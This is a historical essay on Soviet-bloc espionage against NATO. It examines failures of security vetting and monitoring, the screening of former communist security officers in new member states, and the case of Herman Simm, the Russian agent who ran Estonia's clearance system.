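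Some insiders become spies only after they are hired. The clearest example from NATO headquarters is Robert van de Viele, who worked in its library in Paris. In 1961 he passed secret NATO documents to a Romanian diplomat, Mihai Caraman. He told the court that Caraman was "a very pleasant person" (The Press, *Spy gaoled in France*, 1970) and was sentenced to eight years in prison. Vetting before he was hired could hardly have predicted this friendship. Lorenzen may be another example if her relationship with Will led her to spy.

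Neither explanation accounts for how long these people kept spying. Hambleton photographed documents for about four years and Rupp for more than ten. Pâques was at NATO for less than a year, but he had already been taking papers out of French defence offices, and nobody stopped him at the door. Even occasional bag searches would have put both Pâques and Rupp at serious risk of being caught.

The need-to-know rule also failed to limit the damage. Pâques, a press official, had no obvious reason to know where NATO's radars in Turkey were. He learned such things partly by talking to colleagues, who had clearances themselves and assumed that his made him safe. His clearance did harm because people took it as proof of loyalty, when it showed only that a government had checked him and found nothing it considered serious.

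The best-documented spies therefore got in because vetting failed, and most of the damage happened because they were not watched properly afterwards. Monitoring is also easier to improve than vetting, since a security officer can notice someone taking a classified paper to lunch without knowing what that person believes. If the reports about Imre are accurate, this kind of attention caught him. However, these are only the cases that came to light, so we can learn little from them about spies in general. The larger studies of people convicted of espionage address that question.

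### Who found them

A defector's information exposed Pâques, and captured files exposed Rupp. Canadian police uncovered Hambleton long after he had left NATO, Lorenzen gave herself away by leaving, and someone at the headquarters allegedly saw what Imre was doing. None of the five accounts credits the original vetting or a clearance renewal with finding the spy.

Defectors were valuable because they had seen the other side's records, but they also had large gaps in their knowledge. Werner Stiller, an officer of East Germany's HVA, fled to the West in January 1979 with a stack of microfiche film four inches thick, according to the Press Herald. Lorenzen disappeared about six weeks later. She or her handlers may have feared what Stiller might reveal, but the timing does not prove it. Stiller worked on scientific and technical espionage, and Rupp, who was already at NATO, continued spying for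 another ten years.

Acting on a defector's word can also do harm. Golitsyn said that the Soviet Union had 53 highly placed agents in France. Chalet estimated that Golitsyn's statements made more than 800 people potential suspects, while Chalet's whole service had at most 700 staff. Investigators could follow only a few of the suspects, and several prominent men remained under suspicion for the rest of their lives. Time's *The Sapphire Affair* reported that Golitsyn's information eventually unmasked some 200 agents, well above the number that the French investigation alone can support.

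Golitsyn's information helped to catch Pâques, but in the United States, excessive faith in his theories set off a search for traitors inside the CIA and made later sources harder to use. *In his defector he trusted*, from the French intelligence research centre CF2R, describes about twenty later defectors who could not convince suspicious officers that they were genuine.

The fall of the East German government made it possible to count its agents from its own records, which were more reliable because nobody had written them to please a Western interrogator. They included SIRA, a database of incoming intelligence, and Rosenholz, a set of filmed card indexes. Markus Wolf had written that his service had at most about 1,000 sources in West Germany, of whom perhaps 50 to 100 were valuable. A paper published by BStU, the German authority that then looked after the Stasi's records, found no reason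 in the registers to revise that order of magnitude. If so, Rupp was one of a small number of highly productive agents.

Russia did not open its intelligence files as Germany opened the Stasi's, although Vasili Mitrokhin, a former KGB archivist, brought a large collection of material to Britain in 1992. Public knowledge of Soviet agents at NATO therefore depends heavily on a few defectors and on spies who confessed.

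### What changed afterwards

The 1955 rules remained in force after the first three cases. NATO's *Downgrading Programme* (1978) records that officials still cited them that year when they asked for a review of old papers. Around 1981 the alliance adopted what NATO's archivists call a "revised and stricter" security policy. The archivists mention it because it slowed the release of old documents, and they do not attribute it to any spy. Lorenzen's defection two years earlier may have contributed to the change, but this is conjecture.

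Rupp went on photographing documents at home for about eight years after NATO adopted the stricter policy. Tighter rules on releasing old papers could not affect his access to current ones.

Member states responded mainly with prosecutions. France and Germany tried their own nationals, and Britain tried a Canadian. Allies also shared information about particular suspects. These responses did not change the division of work that NATO's founders had chosen.

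West Germany's allies could not have reopened either of the two clearances it had granted. They could show its nationals fewer documents, complain, or wait for the next defector. In Rupp's case, they waited until East Germany, which he spied for, no longer existed.

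## Vetting the former Warsaw Pact services, 1995 to 2009

The Stasi had 91,000 employees when the East German government collapsed. West Germany could close it at once because West German police and intelligence officers took over the work. Guenter Bormann, who ran the legal office at the Stasi archive, told the NZ Herald that no other country in the Soviet bloc could do this. The new governments in Warsaw, Budapest, Bucharest and Sofia had to rely on at least some officers trained by the communists.

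This became NATO's concern when those governments asked to join. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic became members in 1999. In November 2002 the allies invited Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia (Congressional Research Service, *NATO Applicant States*, 2003), and all seven joined in 2004. All the new members except Slovenia, which had been part of Yugoslavia, had belonged to the Warsaw Pact or the Soviet Union.

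Each new member now cleared its own nationals for the whole alliance. Some of the officials who ran or advised the new vetting systems had learned their work under KGB supervision, and they were judging people with the same background.

### What NATO asked for

In April 1999 NATO launched the Membership Action Plan, a programme to prepare candidates for joining. Only one sentence of the plan covers the security a candidate must have in place by the day it joins. It requires "sufficient safeguards and procedures" to protect the most sensitive information in line with NATO's security policy. Candidates could ask for courses on vetting staff and on protecting buildings, documents and computers. They were also expected to accede to the 1997 agreement on the security of information, which succeeded the members' 1950 promise. Each year, every candidate wrote a programme of its preparations, and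 the allies responded with a report on its progress.

In practice, a candidate country needed a secrecy law, a national security authority, and new vetting for officials who would see NATO papers. Slovakia opened its National Security Office in November 2001 because NATO required one, according to the encyclopedia entry *Slovakia, Intelligence and Security*.

The plan left all decisions to the candidates, described its chapters as topics for discussion rather than criteria for membership, and did not mention former communist officers. In the candidate states, as in the older member states, the NATO Office of Security's inspections did not cover personal files. Sometimes the candidate's own government had no such files to read. The KGB had removed its most sensitive papers from Estonia before the country regained control of its archives, so Moscow knew more than the Estonian government about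 who had worked for the Soviet services.

Candidates for NATO membership passed their secrecy laws in a hurry. In April 2002 the Romanian press reported that a colonel from the country's intelligence service had burst in on a committee of senators and told them that Brussels wanted the bill passed by the 16th. The senators approved it. NATO's security policy was not public, so Romanian voters could not tell which restrictions the alliance required and which their own officials had added.

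Bulgaria adopted its secrecy law in the same month. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Attacks on the Press 2002*, parliament also suspended the public's partial access to communist-era secret-police files. Those files could have helped journalists and opposition politicians find out who had worked for the old services, so a measure meant to reassure the allies made it harder for people outside the government to check its officials.

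### Czech bans and Polish declarations

Czechoslovakia acted first, with a 1991 screening law that barred former secret-police officers, informers and senior Communist Party officials from a wide range of important public posts. The interior ministry searched the old police files and issued each candidate a certificate. The method was strict and fairly simple to run, but it depended on the files being complete and accurate. When the country split in 1993, the Czech Republic kept the law and Slovakia stopped using it.

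A Polish law of 1997 required people who held or sought senior public posts to declare whether they had worked for the communist security services. An admission became public but did not disqualify them, whereas lying led to a ten-year ban from such posts. This gave officials a reason to admit their past, as long as they feared that a surviving file would expose a lie.

In 1990, commissions reviewed the officers of Poland's civilian secret police, as *A Polish Model of the Intelligence Service Reform in 1990* (Polak and Galij-Skarbińska, 2017) describes. Military intelligence went through no comparable review, although it had been Poland's channel to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. Poland dissolved that service seven years after joining NATO.

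Klawe's *Dissolution of the Military Intelligence Services* (2024) places the 2006 decision to dissolve the services within the governing party's programme for a "Fourth Republic", which promised a clean break with the communist past. Two new services, one for intelligence and one for counter-intelligence, replaced them. An American embassy cable from that year, quoted in WL Central's *Cablegate* (2012), reported that the minister in charge of the special services wanted tough vetting and fewer staff. The diplomats were cautious about the stated motive, writing that the aim was "allegedly" to purge officers trained by the Soviet Union and East Germany.

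A further law required the president to publish a report on what the old service's staff had done outside their proper duties. Macierewicz's *Raport o działaniach żołnierzy i pracowników WSI* was the result and runs to 374 pages. Few governments have exposed one of their own intelligence services so fully, and foreign services would have read the report as closely as Polish voters did.

### Estonia's offer to former KGB staff

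Estonia could not screen people against files that were in Russia, so its parliament asked them to confess in return for secrecy. The Riigikogu's *Procedure for Registration and Disclosure of Persons* (1995) gave anyone living in Estonia who had served in or knowingly helped the Soviet or Nazi security services one year to confess to the Internal Security Service. They had to give their post, dates of service and activities, but could leave out anything that might incriminate them or their family. The state would publish the names of those who lied, or who stayed silent and were found out. A person facing publication had a month to see the evidence and contest it, and the Internal Security Service had to prove its case.

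The purpose was to reduce blackmail. The drafters argued that former KGB staff were a danger because foreign services could easily blackmail or re-recruit them, according to the Estonian Internal Security Service's *Disclosure of employees of security organisations*. An officer who had confessed had much less to fear from a Russian threat to inform his government, which already knew. Moscow could still threaten to tell his neighbours, because the confession was secret. An officer who stayed silent was betting that Moscow would never expose him, and this gave Moscow a hold over him.

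By 1 April 1996, 1,153 people had confessed. Between 1997 and 2009 the service published 647 more names, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Sõro v. Estonia* (2015). Eesti Elu, an Estonian-Canadian newspaper, gives estimates of 10,000 to 15,000 KGB collaborators in Soviet-occupied Estonia. If those are right, the confessions and published names covered at most about a fifth of them. That share probably understates the law's success, because the estimates may include people who had died or left, and some whom KGB officers only claimed to have recruited.

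Registration did not itself bar anyone from a job. A separate rule required ministers, judges, election candidates and many officials to swear in writing that they had never served an occupying power's security services. That rule expired at the end of 2000, more than three years before Estonia joined NATO.

The law also affected people in minor jobs. Mihhail Sõro, a KGB driver from 1980 to 1991, did not confess. The service published his name and current job in 2004, and he said he had to leave that job as a result. An Estonian appeal court reasoned that the state could not establish decades later whether a particular driver had done more than drive. This was a fair point, since at least seven of the 42 drivers on the published lists had risen to higher KGB posts. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless ruled, by four votes to three, that Estonia had violated Sõro's right to private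 life.

The Estonian government founded its counter-intelligence service in 1991 to be independent of the KGB, but the only people in the country who knew how to install wiretaps and similar equipment had learned it in the KGB. The service hired about a dozen of them until it could train replacements, and kept them away from planning and running operations. According to *Estonian Spy Hunters* (Kuczyński, 2018), it emerged years later that most of the group had ties to Russian intelligence.

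### Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia under pressure

The seven countries invited in 2002 needed every NATO member to ratify their entry, which gave the allies more influence over them than they would have later. Bulgaria felt this influence most. A German journalist said in DW's *Skeletons in the Closet* that its service had worked more closely with the KGB than any other in the bloc.

In September 2003 Bulgaria's prime minister, Simeon Saxe-Coburg, chose General Brigo Asparuhov as his security adviser. Asparuhov had served in communist state security for 27 years. The American ambassador, James Pardew, warned publicly that the appointment could harm Bulgaria's image in the alliance, and the British ambassador sent the foreign ministry a formal protest. According to Oxford Business Group's *Economic Update* (2010), a Bulgarian newspaper reported that NATO's Secretary General, George Robertson,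 had told the defence minister to keep Asparuhov away from sensitive papers. Asparuhov declined the post on 15 October.

His defence was reasonable. He had run a Bulgarian intelligence service from 1991 to 1997, and he told a radio interviewer that he had worked with the Americans and every European service in those years, with excellent results that any foreign government could check (RFE/RL, 2003). The allies had apparently been content to cooperate with him when he ran a service, but they objected to him as an adviser once Bulgaria was about to receive NATO's secrets.

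After Bulgaria joined NATO, its own officials refused clearances to General Dimitur Georgiev, who commanded the air force; General Pavlomir Kunchev, whom the army wanted to send to SHAPE; and Emil Vulev, the intended ambassador to NATO. *Bulgarian Top Brass Denied Access to NATO Secrets*, an article from the Institute for War and Peace Reporting, attributes the decision on Georgiev to a state committee made up entirely of Bulgarians. The committee gave no reasons, but its chairwoman, Tsveta Markova, said the main issue in such cases was "disloyalty to Bulgaria in the context of its NATO membership".

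The committee refused Georgiev even though the president and the chief of the general staff both defended him, which is better evidence of a working system than any secrecy law. But the people it refused already had controversial records, and a less prominent officer with a better-hidden past might have passed.

Romania set a narrower test. Screening rules that the government announced on 13 May 2002 denied access to NATO secrets only to people with proven involvement in political repression (RFE/RL, 2002). The Securitate, Romania's communist secret police, had formally disappeared in 1989, but in 1999 one-fifth of the active officers in the main domestic service were officially former Securitate staff (Los Angeles Times, 1999). Travers and Kanterian report that the American government repeatedly asked Romania to remove former Securitate staff.

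Those rules dealt with an officer's past guilt more than the risk he still posed. An officer who had spied abroad alongside the KGB but never harmed a Romanian dissident could have satisfied them and still been a danger to the alliance. The clearance figures were also suspicious. The head of military intelligence said that some 53,000 soldiers and civilians had received clearances in two years, about 500 a week, and he did not say how many applicants had failed.

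Journalists who might have filled the gap faced hostility. On the day the government announced the rules, the defence ministry's press office warned newspapers that "life is short" after they had reprinted an unwelcome article, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Attacks on the Press 2002* (2003).

In Slovakia, the allies wanted Ján Mojžiš to stay as head of the National Security Office. Prime Minister Mikuláš Dzurinda accused him of improper political and economic interests and tried twice in September 2003 to dismiss him, but the cabinet refused both times. American and British diplomats backed the office, and the head of NATO's security office visited Bratislava during the dispute. Several thousand Slovaks in important posts still needed vetting before the country joined NATO. A Slovak commentator told RFE/RL that if the allies lost confidence in the process, Slovakia could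 end up partly isolated within the alliance. The allies had to judge one official's reputation because they could not examine his office's decisions.

### Sándor Laborc

In December 2007 Hungary's prime minister, Ferenc Gyurcsány, made Sándor Laborc director of the National Security Office, Hungary's counter-intelligence service. *KGB-Trained Hungarian Has NATO Role* (Dempsey, 2008) cites members of the Hungarian parliament's national security committee as saying that Laborc had spent 1983 to 1989 at the KGB's Dzerzhinsky Academy in Moscow. The committee had debated the nomination for five hours in late November, and Laborc had failed to win a majority of its 11 votes, but the vote was not binding. The minister responsible for the services, György Szilvásy, had recommended him as a man of "unquestioned professional credentials".

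An earlier Hungarian rule would have stopped the appointment. Until the Socialists won the 2002 election, officials who had served in Moscow for more than a year could not rise above head of department.

In January 2008 Hungary took its turn chairing NATO's Special Committee, in which the heads of the members' security services analyse and share intelligence. Laborc, a graduate of the KGB's academy, held the chair for a year. The New York Sun's *Nato Post For Ex-Spy Trained by KGB* explains that the post rotated automatically among the 26 members, so no ally had chosen him. Nine years earlier, the Membership Action Plan had named the committee as one of two that could meet candidate countries to discuss their security.

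Some delegations told Dempsey they had not known about Laborc's training, although it had become public in Hungary the previous autumn. NATO's spokesman would not comment on personnel or intelligence, and several delegations, including the American one, also declined to comment. The diplomats who talked did so anonymously. One predicted that some countries would hold back intelligence and said he could not assume that Laborc's attitudes had changed much. A senior diplomat from eastern Europe thought the delegations could not block the appointment, because questioning it would have meant asking the Hungarian prime minister about Laborc's past. A Western diplomat believed one phone call from the American ambassador would have been enough to block it.

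Gyurcsány's office replied that "not a single ambassador protested" and that its partners were satisfied with their cooperation. Both sides could have been telling the truth, since an ally can send less intelligence without protesting. The anonymous predictions don't establish how much intelligence, if any, allies withheld in 2008. The limits that allies later placed on Hungary arose from a different dispute.

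Asparuhov, the Bulgarian, gave up a post as an adviser after the allies objected in public, while the Hungarian kept a post at the centre of NATO's intelligence work. This was partly because Hungary was already a member, whereas Bulgaria was still waiting for other parliaments to approve its membership. The allies also pressed much harder in 2003 than in 2008, so we cannot know whether Hungary would have resisted the same pressure.

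The press reports of 2008 did not allege that Laborc had passed anything to Russia. In August 2009, *Spooking the spooks* (Spear's, 2009) reported that he planned to resign on 1 September and linked his decision to a criminal investigation of UD Zrt., a private Hungarian security firm.

### Should former service have disqualified people?

The case for exclusion rests on personal ties as much as on ideology. Former KGB officers in Estonia kept in touch with schoolmates and colleagues in Russia, many of whom had joined the new Russian services. Kuczyński notes that in each of Estonia's notorious espionage scandals, the Russian officer who recruited or supervised the agent had once worked for the KGB in Soviet Estonia. The wiretap specialists are the strongest evidence for exclusion. The government knew about their past and restricted their work, yet most of them still turned out to have Russian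 ties. But there were only about a dozen of them, and they worked in the former Soviet republic whose service Russia was watching most closely.

The argument weakens with time. Péter Balázs, a Hungarian economist who supported Gyurcsány's government, said that nobody should lose a job because of a stay in Moscow twenty years earlier. A clean record also proves little about loyalty. RFE/RL pointed out that a court in France, which had never been in the Warsaw Pact, had recently convicted a senior army officer of leaking NATO's bombing plans to Yugoslavia. Rupp, Pâques and Hambleton would all have passed vetting that checked only for service in a communist agency.

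Opponents of blanket removal argued that the new services needed skills that only the old officers had, as Estonia found with its wiretaps. They also argued that if admitting a past connection ends a career, people hide it, and a foreign service that holds the proof can blackmail them. Asking about the past can therefore increase the danger if the penalty for a truthful answer is too harsh. Poland and Estonia tried to reduce that penalty, and their approach suited countries with missing files better than the Czech ban did. It worked only on people who thought that the state might otherwise find out.

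Hungary's old limit on promotion seems the most sensible of the rules, because it let the state use an officer's knowledge while keeping him out of the posts where a single traitor could do the most harm. Those posts clearly include heads of service and the officials who run vetting, who can see who else is under suspicion. Excluding people only from those posts would have lost little expertise and would have blocked Laborc's appointment. It would not have stopped an official who reached such a post without a disqualifying record and then chose to spy, as Herman Simm did. He ran Estonia's clearance system while working for Russia.

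## Herman Simm: the spy who ran Estonia's clearance system

Herman Simm headed Estonia's national security authority from June 2004 to November 2006. His office issued the certificates that let Estonians see NATO and European Union secrets, and handled the classified papers that allies sent to Tallinn. He had been working for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, since 1995.

The Estonian Internal Security Service, then called the Security Police in English, arrested Herman Simm in September 2008. Its *Annual Review 2008* gives the fullest public account of the case, listing his posts, the dates of his clearance and the papers that investigators could prove he had collected. The review is a better source than most of the press coverage, but the service had also vetted Simm, so it had a reason to play down its own mistakes.

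### From Soviet police colonel to keeper of secrets

Simm joined the Soviet police (the militia) in Tallinn in 1966. He became a Communist Party member, received 44 commendations and rose to colonel in 1990. The KGB first contacted him in 1968. From 1985 until Soviet rule ended in 1991, he was a confidential KGB informant who watched foreigners visiting Estonia. The Security Police thought he had volunteered for much of this work.

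*New Documents Reveal Truth on NATO's 'Most Damaging' Spy*, a Der Spiegel article (Schmid and Ulrich, 2010), describes how Simm became a popular hero by organising the defence of the seat of government when communist hardliners attacked it in May 1990. After Estonia's independence he became police chief of the county around Tallinn in 1993 and head of the national police in December 1994. Less than six months later the government removed him over corruption allegations, which he denied. He refused a more junior post and left the police on 31 July 1995.

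On 3 August Simm started work at the defence ministry as head of an information analysis bureau. He had probably already agreed to spy. He later said that on holiday in Tunisia that July he had met Valeri Zentsov, a former KGB officer from Estonia who now worked for the SVR. By his account, Zentsov threatened to reveal Simm's KGB past, and after four beers Simm gave in, on condition that he got back his rank of colonel. NATO's investigators thought he might never have stopped working for Moscow.

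In August 1996 Simm took charge of the ministry's service for state secrets, and in February 2001 he became head of a department for protecting them. Estonia joined NATO on 29 March 2004. Two months later Simm became head of both the ministry's security department and the national security authority. The president decorated him in February 2006 for his service to the nation. That November the ministry moved him to a post as an adviser, and he left on 31 March 2008. He held a Top Secret clearance from November 1995 until six weeks after he left.

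### What he could see and what he took

An Estonian security official called Simm a "gold-card operative" for the years 2004 to 2006, according to Lobjakas's *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole* (2009). Warsaw Institute's *An important Russian spy in NATO released* (2019) claims that every document NATO and its members sent to Estonia in those years passed through his hands. Leivat's *Portrait of a well placed mole, Herman Simm revisited* (2015) reports that he could also read national papers meant for the president, the prime minister, the foreign minister and the commander of the armed forces.

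Simm could hand over allied secrets only if the allies had chosen to share them with Estonia. The United States, Britain, France and Germany, which have the largest intelligence services in the alliance, carefully filtered what they gave to NATO's then 26 members and kept some secrets for themselves or a few trusted partners.

Investigators proved that he had collected the following classified papers for the SVR:

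| Origin of the papers | Restricted | Confidential | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 4 | 1 | 19 |
| Other states and international organisations | 82 | 247 | 33 |

That makes 386 documents, more than nine in ten of them from Estonia's partners. None was Top Secret, although his clearance covered that level. From September 2001 he also collected at least 2,908 documents that Estonia had marked for internal use. They concerned defence policy, the armed forces, and communication and security systems.

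These two totals probably explain why press reports differ so much. Estonia's prosecutor-general spoke of "a few hundred" classified documents, while Kimer's *The Estonian Spy* (2009) gave a total of nearly 3,000. The Irish Times' *Estonian spy jailed for passing information to Russia* mentioned more than 2,000 pages, and Maclean's ran the headline *Simm sold 3,000 pages of intelligence to the Russians*. Warsaw Institute described about 3,000 "secret documents", which is misleading because most were internal papers below the classified grades. The Security Police figures are the most reliable, but they are minimums, because they cover what investigators could prove after 13 years of spying and Simm passed on some information by word of mouth.

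### Why his post was worse than any file

As head of the national security authority, Simm decided whom other countries would trust. The damage he could do in that role was harder to repair than the loss of a defence plan, which a government can replace once it learns an enemy has it.

The Security Police investigated most of the Estonians who applied for a clearance, and the armed forces checked their own people. Simm's office then issued the certificates for access to NATO and EU information. An ally that received a confirmation from Tallinn could not tell that a Russian agent was responsible for it. He could have helped someone Moscow wanted in place get a clearance, or made trouble for an officer who was starting to suspect him. No published evidence shows that he did either, but once the allies knew about Simm, they had good reason to question every Estonian certificate issued while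 he was in charge.

The post also gave him information about people. A vetting file records weaknesses that worry a government, such as debts, drinking and affairs, and foreign recruiters look for the same ones. Schmid and Ulrich report that Simm had to answer up to 60 questions about each candidate, on subjects such as hobbies and any weakness for cars, women or alcohol. They present this as part of his official work, but Leivat, who drew on their article, describes the questions as instructions from Moscow for spotting possible recruits. Whichever is right, Simm's conviction covered collecting personal data that could help a foreign service recruit other Estonians.

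In 2006 Simm also attended a counter-espionage conference in the Dutch town of Brunssum, where the organisers gave participants a CD naming all known and suspected Russian spies working against NATO, along with details of double agents. Simm passed it to the SVR. From the list, Moscow could work out which of its spies the allies had identified and which they had missed. He went to a second such conference in 2007, after losing his post as head of the authority. NATO's investigators also worried about his visits to the alliance's annual security conferences in Mons.

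Simm may also have received warnings about other people. NATO bodies must now report concerns about their staff to the parent state. If they already did so in 2005, a report about an Estonian staff member in Brussels would have gone to Simm's office.

Before Estonia joined NATO, the alliance's experts checked whether it protected state secrets as required and concluded that it did. Simm had been helping to build the country's system for protecting them since the 1990s. The rules and procedures may well have been sound, but the official in charge of them was working for Russia.

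### Meetings, money and motives

Simm copied or photographed documents and delivered them outside Estonia, often on business trips and holidays. His meetings with the SVR rarely stood out, because a defence official of an EU country has many reasons to travel in Europe. Schmid and Ulrich count 16 meetings with Zentsov in ten countries and 14 with his next handler. The Security Police had established 15 by early 2009, but its wording doesn't make clear whether that means meetings or countries.

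Simm's pay was modest. *The Herman Simm story, as told by Russian magazine Ogonjok* (Leivat, 2009) reports that he told the magazine he started on 200 to 300 dollars a month and later received 1,000 euros. Der Spiegel also gives 1,000 euros a month, with 200 more for health care and a 5,000 euro bonus for the Brunssum CD. Investigators proved a total of 1.3 million Estonian kroons, or about 85,000 euros. Lobjakas reported at least 100,000 dollars and Maclean's about 131,000, which look like conversions of the same sum at different exchange rates. The amount in kroons is the most reliable figure, though it is again a minimum.

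In his early years at the ministry, Simm also sold information to the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. Schmid and Ulrich write that it concerned Russians and criminal groups in the Baltic states. Raudsepp (2012), in *Covert Games of Russia's Foreign Policy*, a review of a book by the British journalist Edward Lucas, describes it as secret information about Estonia and says the Estonians have since received an apology for it. Germany, a NATO member, was therefore paying an official of a country that hoped to join the alliance while he was also working for Russia.

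Simm told investigators that the SVR had blackmailed him into spying, but he told the Russian magazine that there had been no blackmail, although the Russians knew everything about him and his family. The Security Police did not believe that threats could explain 13 years of diligent work. They thought he was bitter about losing the top police job and wanted money and, even more, recognition. The SVR understood his desire for recognition and told him that he had become a major general and won a medal, which his handler showed him on a computer screen. At their last meeting, the handler admitted that the rank and the medals had never existed.

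In prison, Simm gave Lucas a nobler reason for spying. He said that if Russia had lacked information, it might have feared an attack and struck Estonia first. Rupp's defenders and Pâques had made much the same argument about the Cold War. It is less convincing in Simm's case, because the encryption systems and personal files he collected would hardly have reassured anyone about NATO's intentions.

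### How a careless handler exposed him

Estonia declined to renew Zentsov's residence permit in 1999 and deported him that autumn. In November 2001 he handed Simm over to Sergei Yakovlev, who posed as a Portuguese businessman called Antonio Graf. Yakovlev was an "illegal", an intelligence officer who lives abroad under a false identity and has no visible link to an embassy. The Security Police considered this a sensible move by the SVR, because Estonian officers watching the Russian embassy would not notice Simm.

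But Yakovlev also carelessly tried to recruit other people, including a senior Lithuanian official. Lithuanian counter-intelligence began an investigation that led first to Yakovlev and then to Simm, according to *Tallinn's Revolutionary Approach to Stopping Russian Spies* (2014). This fits an Irish Times report from soon after the arrest, *'Catastrophic' situation after Estonian unmasked as spy*, that someone in another NATO country had told the alliance about an approach. People in Estonia had also reported Yakovlev, and the Security Police thanked them in its review.

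Other allies helped, though accounts differ on which. Schmid and Ulrich name the BND and the American FBI. The Moscow Times' *'Untold' Story Warns of Russia's Spy Capability* credits the CIA.

The Security Police opened a criminal case on 26 May 2008 and watched Simm for almost four months. The operation nearly failed because Vladimir Veitman, one of the service's own technical specialists, told his Russian handlers that Simm was under surveillance. Veitman was a former KGB employee whom the service had cleared, and he had been working for Russian intelligence since 2002. The Security Police says it still managed to keep Simm from finding out. Estonia learned of the leak only after it arrested Veitman in 2013.

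On 16 September Yakovlev phoned Simm's mobile, which he had never done before, and cancelled a meeting, citing illness. The police recorded the call. Schmid and Ulrich treat it as a blatant breach of the SVR's rules. Veitman's warning may explain it instead. If the SVR already knew that Simm was exposed, it had little reason to protect the line and good reason to keep Yakovlev away. Nobody has confirmed this explanation.

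Police arrested Simm and his wife three days later at a shopping centre near their home. Officers found classified documents, cameras and a computer with pictures of papers he had passed on in the couple's house and country home. Simm confessed at once, and Yakovlev disappeared.

### What NATO's investigators concluded

NATO sent a team to Tallinn that autumn (Withers, 2008, *Defense Ministry pressured as US investigates Simm*). The alliance has not published the team's classified 141-page damage report, but Schmid and Ulrich described it in 2010. According to them, the investigators called Simm the spy "most damaging in Alliance history" and believed that he had handed over thousands of documents. He had given away information on how NATO bought, installed, maintained and used its encryption systems, and a wide range of intelligence reports on terrorism, secret military plans and counter-espionage.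 The investigators concluded that the alliance had become more vulnerable to cyber attacks because its opponents now knew its weak points.

Estonian officials gave a milder assessment. Raivo Aeg, the head of the Security Police, said after the verdict that there had been "no irreversible catastrophe". He called the damage fragmentary and said no system would have to be rebuilt from scratch. Officials also told Lobjakas that Estonia and its allies had lost no agents because of Simm. Aeg had a reason to reassure people, while the NATO team had a reason to err towards overstating the damage, because underestimating it would leave the alliance exposed.

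The finding on encryption is the most convincing, because Estonian officials also accepted that Simm had compromised communication systems and Yakovlev had asked for exactly this material. The account of the Brunssum CD is also easy to believe, although the story that it reached Vladimir Putin's desk comes from a handler who was flattering his agent.

The claim that no spy had ever betrayed so many military secrets for so long is much weaker. Simm spied for 13 years, but Estonia was in NATO for only the last four and a half, and he lost his best access two and a half years after it joined. Rupp spied at NATO headquarters for longer than those four and a half years. Simm's case could still be worse because of the post he held, but comparing volume and duration doesn't establish that.

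Some of the damage that newspapers attributed to Simm probably never happened. In 2008 several of them speculated that he had betrayed American plans for a missile shield. Lobjakas pointed out that missile defence and NATO's work on cyber defence in Estonia largely came after Simm had lost full access. Schmid and Ulrich suggest that the 2007 cyber attacks on Estonia demonstrated the danger of Simm's leaks, but attackers can overwhelm the websites of banks and newspapers without any NATO secrets.

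The Security Police saw some consolation in Simm's working for the SVR, because military secrets of this kind would have been most useful to the Russian general staff and its intelligence service, the GRU. The harm he did depended partly on how much the SVR was willing to share with the GRU.

### Would better vetting have caught him?

The Security Police argued that vetting could not have stopped Simm, and concluded that a background check is "not a miracle remedy". In 1995 the law gave the service ten days to check him. Any refusal had to rest on reasons that could survive a challenge in court, and the check found none. Later checks found nothing either, and he was punctual, careful and demanding at work.

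It also wrote that the SVR had not yet recruited him at the time of the check. This is hard to reconcile with its own dates. It says he was collecting material for the SVR from the summer of 1995, and he received his clearance on 29 November. Even if officers finished the first check before he went to Tunisia, he was already a spy when they carried out the later ones.

Ten days were enough to find some warning signs. Simm had served in the Soviet police for 25 years and had just lost his job over allegations of corruption. A cautious official could reasonably have denied him access to secrets on those grounds, but Estonia had few experienced people to choose from. Estonia held no file recording the decisive fact, that he had worked for the KGB, and he evidently did not confess it under the 1995 law.

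A better opportunity to expose Simm came in 2000. The Warsaw Institute reports that Major Riho Ühtegi, the commander of military intelligence, asked the director of the Security Police to look into Simm because he was too interested in military matters outside his job. A few months later Simm became head of the new department for protecting secrets. The Security Police did not mention this warning in its review. If the report is accurate, an inquiry then could have exposed him more than three years before he saw NATO's papers as a member state's representative.

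Simm's wealth was another sign. He owned half a dozen properties, collected expensive paintings and took frequent holidays. The sum he is known to have received from Russia would not explain all of that, so a check of his finances might have led investigators to the BND's payments first. Still, they could have made that check without KGB archives, and nobody seems to have asked how he paid for it all.

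More careful vetting in 1995 might therefore have kept Simm out of the ministry, but probably only by rejecting him for his background, without discovering that he was a spy. Proper aftercare had a much better chance of exposing him, but colleagues least expect to have to report the person responsible for a ministry's security.

From January 2009 only two Estonian agencies carried out security checks, the Security Police and the Information Board, which is the foreign intelligence service. Each checks the other's director and deputy director. The Security Police did not present this as a response to Simm, but it is a sensible protection for any vetting system, because leaders do not depend on their own subordinates for clearance. It helps only if each service is willing to act on doubts about the other's director.

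### Prosecution in the open

On 25 February 2009 a court in Tallinn convicted Simm of treason and sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison, close to the maximum of 15. It also ordered him to pay 20 million kroons (about 1.3 million euros) in damages. Prosecutors suspected that his wife had helped him but dropped the case against her for lack of evidence. Two Russian diplomats lost their accreditation at NATO headquarters in retaliation for the spying, according to the Associated Press (2019).

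Simm was convicted through a plea agreement in a closed trial. The Security Police explained that a full trial could have taken up to a year in the first court alone, and that everyone involved would have needed a clearance for foreign secrets. Estonia's allies were waiting to learn what they had lost, so a quick confession helped them more than a long trial would have.

Estonia was open in other ways. It announced the arrest, published the numbers of stolen papers and named both handlers. Defense One's *The Making of a Russian Spy* (2019) explains that most countries prefer to exchange captured spies quietly. Aleksander Toots, the deputy director of the Estonian service, said publicity helps destroy the myth that Russian services are invincible. NATO's spokespeople, by contrast, declined to discuss the case, and the public knows about the damage report only because journalists obtained it.

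In November 2008 an unnamed official in Brussels told Der Spiegel that the allies had to assume Russia had "a number of Simms in the Baltic States". The defence ministry in Tallinn argued that exposing Simm had made Estonia look more trustworthy. The Security Police said more narrowly that the case had harmed the country's image with the Western public but improved its standing with other services. That seems plausible, because partner services can see how an investigation went and newspaper readers learn only about the spy.

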